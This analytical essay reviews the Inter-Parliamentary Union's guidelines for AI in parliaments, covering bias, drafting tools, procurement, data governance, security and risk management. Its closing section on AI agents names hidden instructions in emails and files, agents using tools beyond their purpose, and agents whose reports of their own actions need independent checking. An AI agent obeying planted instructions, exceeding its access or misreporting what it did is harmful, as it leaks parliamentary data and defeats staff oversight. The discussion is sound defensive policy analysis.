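A clerk who spends five seconds on each of 3,000 submissions that software has sorted will finish in just over four hours. At two minutes each, the job takes 100 hours. A parliament that allows four hours has chosen quasi-automation, even if it describes the arrangement as human-in-the-loop in its policy. It would do better to check a few hundred submissions properly. It could also plant some errors among them to measure how many the clerk catches, as long as someone removes the errors afterwards.

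### How bias enters a system

The IPU sorts bias into three groups. Cognitive biases are people's errors of judgement, data biases give some things too much weight in a data set, and processing biases come from the way developers build and test a system. The three lists have 45 entries in total, and temporal bias (the use of data from an unrepresentative or outdated period) appears in two of the lists. Many of the examples have little to do with parliaments, such as those about used cars, soft drinks and whether cats are better than dogs.

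According to the IPU, biases usually start as habits or unconscious actions, which over time become biases in data and processing. One of its parliamentary examples is a data set from surveys that only people with the same party ideology completed. With a few details added, the example could work like this:

1. Staff send a survey on a transport bill to people they know, who mostly support one party. Their preference for people like themselves is affinity bias, a cognitive bias.
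2. The answers underrepresent everyone else. This is sampling bias, a data bias.
3. A developer trains software on the answers to predict public opinion, and tests it on more answers from the same people. The software passes, because the test has the same gap as the data. This is evaluation bias, a processing bias.

Members who trust the prediction may then see less reason to consult anyone else, and the next data set will be no better.

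The sequence is helpful because it draws attention to decisions people made long before anyone bought software, but it does not explain every bias. A broken sensor or an old data set can distort results without any prejudice, and the IPU notes that processing biases can arise without discriminatory intent.

The IPU also misapplies its own categories. In one example, a parliament has spent its innovation budget without finding a suitable algorithm and launches a poor system anyway to justify the cost. The IPU calls this funding bias, which it defines as reporting biased results to please a funder. The example fits much better under the IPU's definition of the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing because of what one has already spent.

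The IPU adapted its diagram of how bias develops partly from a publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides AI bias into systemic, statistical and human types. The IPU's three groups have no clear place for systemic bias, which institutions and society produce. If a committee has always held its hearings in the capital on weekdays, few farmers will appear in its records, even if every clerk was fair. The IPU does tell parliaments to watch for historical bias in records of meetings, but staff who look only for prejudiced colleagues or faulty data could miss it. NIST recommends looking beyond data and software to the social factors that shape technology.

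### Whether fairness needs bias-free data

The IPU defines fairness as treating similar individuals consistently, or treating groups equitably, and concludes that fair decisions "presuppose bias-free data and algorithms". This is wrong, or at least far too strong. In the publication the IPU used for its diagram, NIST states that no one can eliminate the risk of bias in an AI system, so by the IPU's standard no decision that relied on AI could be fair.

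Most of the IPU's practical steps do not depend on the claim. The IPU recommends training staff to identify and minimize bias, having IT staff and other offices monitor it together, forming diverse teams, and asking a data ethics committee or a similar team to analyse each project. All of these make sense for a parliament that expects some bias to remain.

A few steps do depend on the claim, and a parliament should rewrite them. For example, the IPU wants data for legislative systems to be free of bias "regarding political-party ideology and previous value judgements". But parliamentary data consists largely of ideology and value judgements, and removing them would leave a poor record of the debate. A parliament should keep the political content, record who said what, and check that each side is present in the data.

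The IPU tells parliaments to identify biases "coming from citizens" and avoid internalizing them. This is reasonable if it means a chatbot should not pick up insults from its users. It would be dangerous in software that sorts letters, because people write to parliament to take sides. A committee needs to hear a tenants' group's views on rent even though they are biased.

Parliaments would do better to set measurable limits on bias than to demand that AI be free of it. The IPU warns of bias in speech-to-text transcription, for example. A parliament could compare error rates for members with different accents or first languages, set the largest gap it will accept, and have a person correct the transcripts of members for whom the software does worse. It could also test a drafting tool by giving it equivalent requests from the government and the opposition. The data would still be biased, but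 members would be treated more equally.

### AI in lawmaking

The IPU is most cautious about lawmaking. It urges extreme caution about core legislative systems, asks for disclosure rules, and wants AI to support members' judgement without replacing it.

The Guidelines base human responsibility partly on the claim that parliamentary work needs a level of judgement and ethical consideration "that current AI systems cannot replicate". This argument weakens as AI improves. A better reason is that voters choose their members and can remove them. That would still be true if a machine had excellent judgement, so the principle should not depend on what AI can do.

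The use cases are much less cautious. At their launch, the IPU called them "potential roadmaps" for adopting AI. In the January 2025 edition, "Bill drafting and amendments" is the largest category, with 21 of the 72 use cases. Some only help staff find or compare texts, but others are part of core legislative work. Italy's Senate describes a system that determines the order in which the chamber votes on amendments. Chile's Chamber of Deputies describes one that determines which type of quorum a bill requires.

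In the Senate of Italy's *Drafting of amendments to legislative texts* (2024), a staff member picks the passage to amend and enters the proposed changes. The AI then writes the draft, a legislative drafting committee reviews it for legal and procedural compliance, and the system logs the work. This is a good model of AI that supports human judgement because people decide what the amendment should do and check the wording.

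Chile's bill drafting assistant is part of CAMINAR, a platform that the Chamber developed in response to the pandemic and the country's political situation. The scenario in the IPU collection has a single step, in which a member opens the platform and it generates and analyses a new bill, including whether it is admissible, what quorum it needs and how to improve it. The scenario doesn't include human review. The "need for human validation at all times" appears only in a list of potential challenges, along with the danger that people will leave the whole task to the language model. Because this validation is essential, it should be a step in the system's design.

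One of the Italian plan's measures of success is also weak. The share of amendments "requiring minimal human intervention" will rise if the drafts improve, but also if reviewers become less attentive. The Senate of Italy would learn more by having a second lawyer recheck a sample of the approved drafts. Neither scenario includes a step for labelling the text as AI-assisted, although the Guidelines ask for this.

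The use cases are hard to reconcile with the call for caution because at least one tool is meant for more than experiments. Chile's plan lists integration into production among its prerequisites. The IPU provides each use case "as is" and accepts no responsibility for its use. The use cases describe plans, not results, so a less experienced parliament could copy one without learning whether it had worked.

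According to PSA Parliaments, a British network of researchers who study legislatures, Italy's parliament has already piloted AI that checks amendments against constitutional and legal limits, and Brazil's Ulysses suite supports work from analysing bills to communicating with citizens.

The consequences of a mistake are a better guide to which AI tools a parliament should allow than the phrase "core legislative systems". Staff, committees and the chamber all have a chance to fix a clumsy clause drafted by AI, but if the software gives the wrong quorum and nobody notices, the chamber could pass a law without enough votes. An official should therefore work out the quorum independently and use the software only as a second check.

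Disclosure rules should follow the same logic. Members have long read out speeches written by their staff, so voters would learn little about whether a member believes a speech from a label saying that AI helped to write it. Disclosure matters more for legal advice, summaries of evidence and the official record, because members of all parties rely on these to be neutral and seldom have time to check them.

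## Procurement, data, security and risk controls

A parliament can acquire AI without deciding to. The IPU points out that suppliers are adding it to ordinary office software, often without making clear where it operates or what it does. The IPU's examples from 2024 include Copilot in Microsoft 365, writing and summarizing tools in Google Docs, and an assistant in Adobe Acrobat.

The Guidelines offer advice that a parliament could apply to an AI assistant added to its office software to search files, summarize documents and draft emails. The advice covers buying the assistant, the data it reads, security and deciding whether to keep it. Much of this advice suits parliaments that build their own systems better than those that buy them.

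### Buying AI inside office software

Before buying, a parliament should assess the supplier's AI ethics and data practices, compare the AI features with its own needs and ethical rules, and put "robust clauses" on data protection and AI accountability into the contract. It should then run a pilot and write rules for switching features on or off according to the sensitivity of the task. For example, it could let staff use an AI assistant for letters to school groups but switch it off for those who handle complaints against members. Once the software is in use, the parliament should keep in touch with the supplier and periodically audit the use and effects of the AI features.

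The advice is sensible but thin. The chapter is three pages long and has no sample clauses, so a negotiator would have to work out what "robust" means. At a minimum, the contract should require the supplier to:

- leave new AI features off until the parliament turns them on;
- keep the parliament's documents out of the training of its models;
- state in which countries it processes the data;
- provide the logs that an audit needs;
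- give several months' notice before it withdraws a model.

The Parliamentary Data Science Hub's meeting in Rome in May 2026 showed why parliaments need notice before a provider withdraws a model. According to the IPU, a provider had switched off one parliament's model two weeks earlier, and staff had to find, test and validate a replacement quickly. Participants thought complete independence from suppliers was unrealistic. They recommended that parliaments identify the suppliers and countries they depend on, plan for disruption, and make it possible to move work to another provider.

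The IPU's *Key points for parliamentary IT managers* makes IT managers responsible for supplier relationships. They will need a lawyer's help, and in a small parliament they will also have little bargaining power with a company like Microsoft, so buying jointly with other parliaments may be the only way to get the contract clauses they need.

Rules based on the sensitivity of the task also miss part of the risk, because an assistant can draw on sensitive files for a harmless task. A researcher might ask for a background note on road safety and receive sentences from a committee's unpublished report. Participants in Rome warned that this could lead to breaches of parliamentary rules. The parliament therefore has to control which documents the assistant can open as well as what people use it for.

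### Data before AI

The Guidelines tell parliaments to put data management in order before they start any AI project, because the quality of a system's output depends on both its training data and the data it uses in operation. A parliament that buys an AI assistant cannot influence the training data, but it controls the files the assistant uses. If a shared drive holds four drafts of a bill, the assistant may write a fluent summary of the wrong one.

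Each data set should have a data owner, who decides how to classify, store and protect it and who has access. The owner appoints a data steward to look after quality, help users with errors and check that people follow the rules. The chief information officer is the custodian of all the data and runs the infrastructure, secures access, makes backups and keeps data consistent across systems. This is a good division of labour, because an IT department that can restore a lost bill from a backup should still not decide who may read a draft.

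The IPU illustrates this with a sample metadata record (a description of a piece of data) for a bill. The record gives the bill's title and issue date, the date it went to the parliamentary board, the date format, and the system and database that hold it. It lists the Secretary of the Parliamentary Board as owner and the Protocol Registration Officer as steward. Two yes-or-no fields show whether the data is personal and whether it is sensitive. If the assistant gives a wrong date for the bill, a clerk can see where the date came from and who can correct it. Recording the date format helps because software that combines records from two systems could otherwise read 3 April as 4 March.

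The sample record has no field for the version of the bill or for whether it is public. The "sensitive" field may not show whether a document is confidential, because the chapter on personal data uses the word for matters such as health, religion and political opinions. A confidential draft report on road building could have "no" in that field. A parliament should add a field for who may see a document and until when.

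Participants in Rome suggested labelling sensitive documents so that AI tools ignore them, but noted that this works only if staff label documents consistently. Emails and working drafts are the hardest to control, and AI office assistants use them most. Access permissions are safer than labels where a parliament can use them, because they prevent an assistant from opening sensitive files and quoting them.

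The Guidelines list six dimensions of data quality:

- **Accessibility:** people can find and retrieve the data quickly.
- **Appropriate amount:** there is enough data for the task, but not too much.
- **Completeness:** nothing necessary is missing.
- **Consistency:** the content is the same in every system.
- **Freedom from errors:** the data agrees with a source known to be correct.
- **Relevance:** the data is useful for the work.

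The list should also include timeliness. The IPU names outdated data as a common problem, and a bill's first draft can be complete and free of errors but still be the wrong text to summarize.

A data governance programme for a whole parliament could take years. Participants in Rome recommended starting with one limited data set and getting the controls right before moving to the next. Published bills and debates would be a good start for the office assistant.

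### Personal data

AI systems should use personal data only where it is essential. Anyone who wants to use it must justify the use, and the data protection officer and the senior people responsible for AI must approve it. Sensitive data needs explicit authorization. Even after approval, staff should anonymize personal data before they enter it into a generative AI tool.

These rules are harder to follow in a parliament than in most offices. Political opinions count as sensitive data, and many letters to members express them. If staff had to seek authorization for each letter, they would soon ignore the rule, so a parliament needs a standing authorization for routine work, with clear limits. Anonymization can also fail. A letter from the only midwife on an island identifies her even if a caseworker removes her name, and removing her job and location as well may make the letter hard to understand.

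The IPU also states that AI systems "must not profile individuals according to their behaviour". Read strictly, this could prohibit using AI to visualize a member's legislative activity or to look for conflicts of interest in members' finances, both of which the guidelines' opening chapter suggests. A parliament could resolve the conflict by allowing analysis of what members do in public office and prohibiting behavioural profiles of citizens and staff.

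The IPU suggests that parliaments concerned about sending data to an outside cloud service run open-source generative models on their own machines. Its claim that this offers "full control over security, data management and integrity" is too optimistic. The data stays in the building, but the parliament has to maintain the system itself, and a badly configured local assistant can still show a confidential file to the wrong employee.

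The European Parliament has chosen a mixture of open and commercial models. Collins (2026) reported in July, in *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*, that the Parliament was about to introduce its own platform, with the open models Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small alongside ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet. Participants in Rome favoured a similar approach, with commercial models where appropriate and stricter requirements for sensitive data and important decisions.

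### Security

The Guidelines describe nine types of attack on AI systems, which fall into five broad classes.

| Threat | Possible effect in a parliament | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs designed to mislead a model | A malicious email gets past the spam filter | Check inputs; train the model on difficult examples; use several models together |
| Tampering with data | A proposal goes to the wrong committee | Restrict and monitor access; check data before use; keep backups |
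| Extracting information from a model | An outsider learns how a member voted in a secret ballot | Use less personal data; add statistical noise; limit queries |
| Overloading a service | The public chatbot fails during a major debate | Filter traffic; limit requests from each user; add capacity |
| Misuse of AI assistants | A clerk gets politically slanted answers | Train staff; restrict what the assistant can access and store; review its logs |

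The statistical noise makes it hard to work out any one person's data from the model's answers, while leaving the answers accurate enough to use.

A parliament that buys its assistant cannot retrain the model or inspect all its training data, so it has to ask the supplier about those defences. It can apply most of the general controls itself. The IPU divides these into four groups:

- **Technical:** encryption, software updates, protection against malware, and firewalls that separate parts of the network.
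- **Organizational:** a security policy, risk assessments, and a response plan written before anything goes wrong.
- **Human:** training, channels for reporting incidents, and "least privilege", which means giving people only the access their work requires.
- **Physical:** restricted computer rooms, fire detection and temperature control.

Ordinary controls like these matter more as attackers use AI. In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Britain's AI minister warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks threatened public institutions (Narayan, 2026). According to the IPU, good security practice can prevent or limit most types of attack, although some attacks on AI systems need specific defences. A parliament with limited money should therefore spend it on passwords, updates and backups before more specialised defences.

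AI-enabled attacks complicate the advice on updates. The IPU recommends testing each update in a controlled environment before installing it, because updates can cause new problems. Testing is still right, but each day of it gives attackers another day to exploit the flaws the update fixes. A parliament should limit testing time and have a faster procedure for serious flaws.

The Guidelines also warn that criminals use AI against organizations that have no AI systems, so a parliament that has decided against AI still needs the general controls.

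### From questionnaire to decision

The IPU describes risk management as a cycle of five phases, which continues until the parliament retires the system:

1. **Assessment:** staff identify the risks, usually with questionnaires.
2. **Analysis:** they compare the risks with the parliament's AI policy and its appetite for risk, and rank them.
3. **Treatment:** they avoid a risk by giving up the activity, reduce it, transfer it to an insurer or contractor, or accept it.
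4. **Communication:** they tell the people concerned about the risks and the measures taken.
5. **Monitoring and review:** they watch the system, investigate incidents and near misses, and update the rules.

Transferring a risk has limits. An insurer can pay for the consequences of a data leak, but citizens will still blame the parliament. Participants in Rome observed that institutions are often legally responsible for data they do not control in practice.

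The Guidelines supply sample questionnaires for three points in an AI system's life. In the authorization questionnaire, the IT unit and the managers who want the system explain what problem it would solve, whom it could harm, whether it conflicts with any law, whose data it would use and what expertise the parliament lacks. Governance staff use the answers to estimate risks and benefits and decide whether to approve the project.

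During development, the project team answers questions about data quality, underrepresented groups, likely hallucinations, weaknesses in testing, and whether anyone could re-identify people in the data. A team that works in short cycles reviews its answers for each new version, and the parliament decides whether to continue, suspend or cancel the project.

Once the system is running, staff report whether they monitor its performance, whether its behaviour meets the parliament's criteria, what users think of it, and what has changed since development.

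The guidelines do not make clear how a parliament should get from its answers to a decision. The IPU mentions a "risk score" but does not explain how to calculate one, and many of the questions, such as "What expertise is missing within parliament", are open-ended and do not produce a number. Two parliaments could therefore give identical answers and reach opposite decisions.

The Guidelines set no level of risk that automatically rules a system out. "Unacceptable" risks can lead a parliament to interrupt a project or remove a system, but the IPU does not define the word. Parliaments reasonably differ in how much risk they will take, but a few problems should stop any project until they are fixed. Good candidates are a conflict with the law, data without an identified owner, and no way to switch the system off. These rules would be more useful than a score, because a high mark for benefits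 could not outweigh them.

A more basic problem is that the process begins when a manager proposes a project. If the office assistant arrives as a feature in a software update, nobody proposes it, so nobody fills in the authorization questionnaire. The development questions are also meant for a team that builds a system, but the assistant's supplier has many of the answers. A parliament should treat turning on a new AI feature as a proposal and require the supplier to help answer the questions. Participants in Rome reached the compatible conclusion that AI policy must explicitly cover commercial products, including risk assessment and human oversight.

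The guidelines' sample questions for systems already in use cover only oversight and transparency. A parliament should add questions on security and privacy, such as whether the supplier has changed the model and which files an AI assistant can now open.

### Development and deployment

The chapter on systems development is mainly for parliaments that build their own AI. It recommends a well-defined life cycle and lists its benefits, but does not set out the steps. The development questionnaire mentions planning, modelling, evaluation, testing and deployment, followed by operation and retirement. The chapter is more specific about comparing the software frameworks that developers use, and gives 12 groups of criteria, from documentation to security.

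A parliament has to decide how much of a task to automate. Besides the three categories in STEP, the IPU includes partial automation, where the system does most of the work and people review its suggestions. The parliament also chooses where the model runs (its own servers, the cloud, users' devices or a combination) and when it processes data. Software that labels old records can run overnight, while a chatbot has to answer immediately. The IPU rightly does not recommend one arrangement for all parliaments.

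The IPU advises giving any new system a small share of the work at first and increasing it gradually while staff monitor the results. The parliament should also be able to return to the previous version if the new one fails. That may be impossible with a supplier's model, because the supplier can withdraw the old version. A parliament that relies on such a model should keep a tested alternative, even if it is only a manual procedure.

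### AI agents

The Guidelines do not mention AI agents, which came into wide use after the IPU published them. An agent with access to a clerk's accounts could read an email, find a file, write a reply and send it without the clerk approving each step. The most closely related passages are one sentence about attackers hijacking "more autonomous AI systems", some advice on assistants, and the option of full automation. Many of the general controls apply to agents, but they leave gaps.

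| Control in the Guidelines | Use with an agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the agent can reach | A separate account with fewer rights than the user's own |
| Checking inputs | Filters what users type | Protection against instructions hidden in emails and files |
| Activity logs | Record what happened | A way to tell the agent's actions from the user's |
| Return to an earlier version | Restores the software | Approval before actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email |
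| Incident response plan | Tells staff whom to call | A plan for an agent that goes wrong without any attacker |

The most serious gap is the lack of separate accounts for AI agents. The Guidelines assign access rights to people by role, so an agent that works through a committee clerk's account can open everything the clerk can, including unpublished reports, even if its task is to book a room.

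Participants in Rome recognized that existing frameworks were not designed for agents. According to the IPU, they identified three risks: malicious instructions in the material an agent processes, agents using their tools beyond the intended purpose, and accidental leaks of information. They proposed building human control into critical steps, overseeing agents independently, and isolating AI operations so that errors do not spread. Independent oversight means, for example, checking the mail server's records instead of trusting an agent's report that it sent no email.

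The participants also expected parliaments to change their procurement by specifying an agent's goals, boundaries and security requirements rather than every action in advance. This is realistic, but a boundary in a contract only helps to settle who pays if the agent crosses it. The parliament also needs technical limits that stop the agent from doing so.

*Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) reported a simpler rule in the US Senate, where staff may use three chat tools for official work but not tools that can independently access internal drives, email or Teams chats. This is compatible with the Guidelines' advice against outright bans on generative AI, because staff still have approved tools. It is also a reasonable default for a parliament that has not yet worked out how to supervise AI agents.

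In the same October statement, Narayan announced a specialist British government capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, including cases where they act beyond their instructions. A parliament's own plan should at least name who can cut off an agent's access, and who will tell the people affected if it has sent something in a member's name.

On 1 July 2026 the IPU still listed practical guidance on governing AI agents as future work. Until it appears, a parliament that wants to experiment could start with an agent that reads only published documents and cannot send, change or delete anything.
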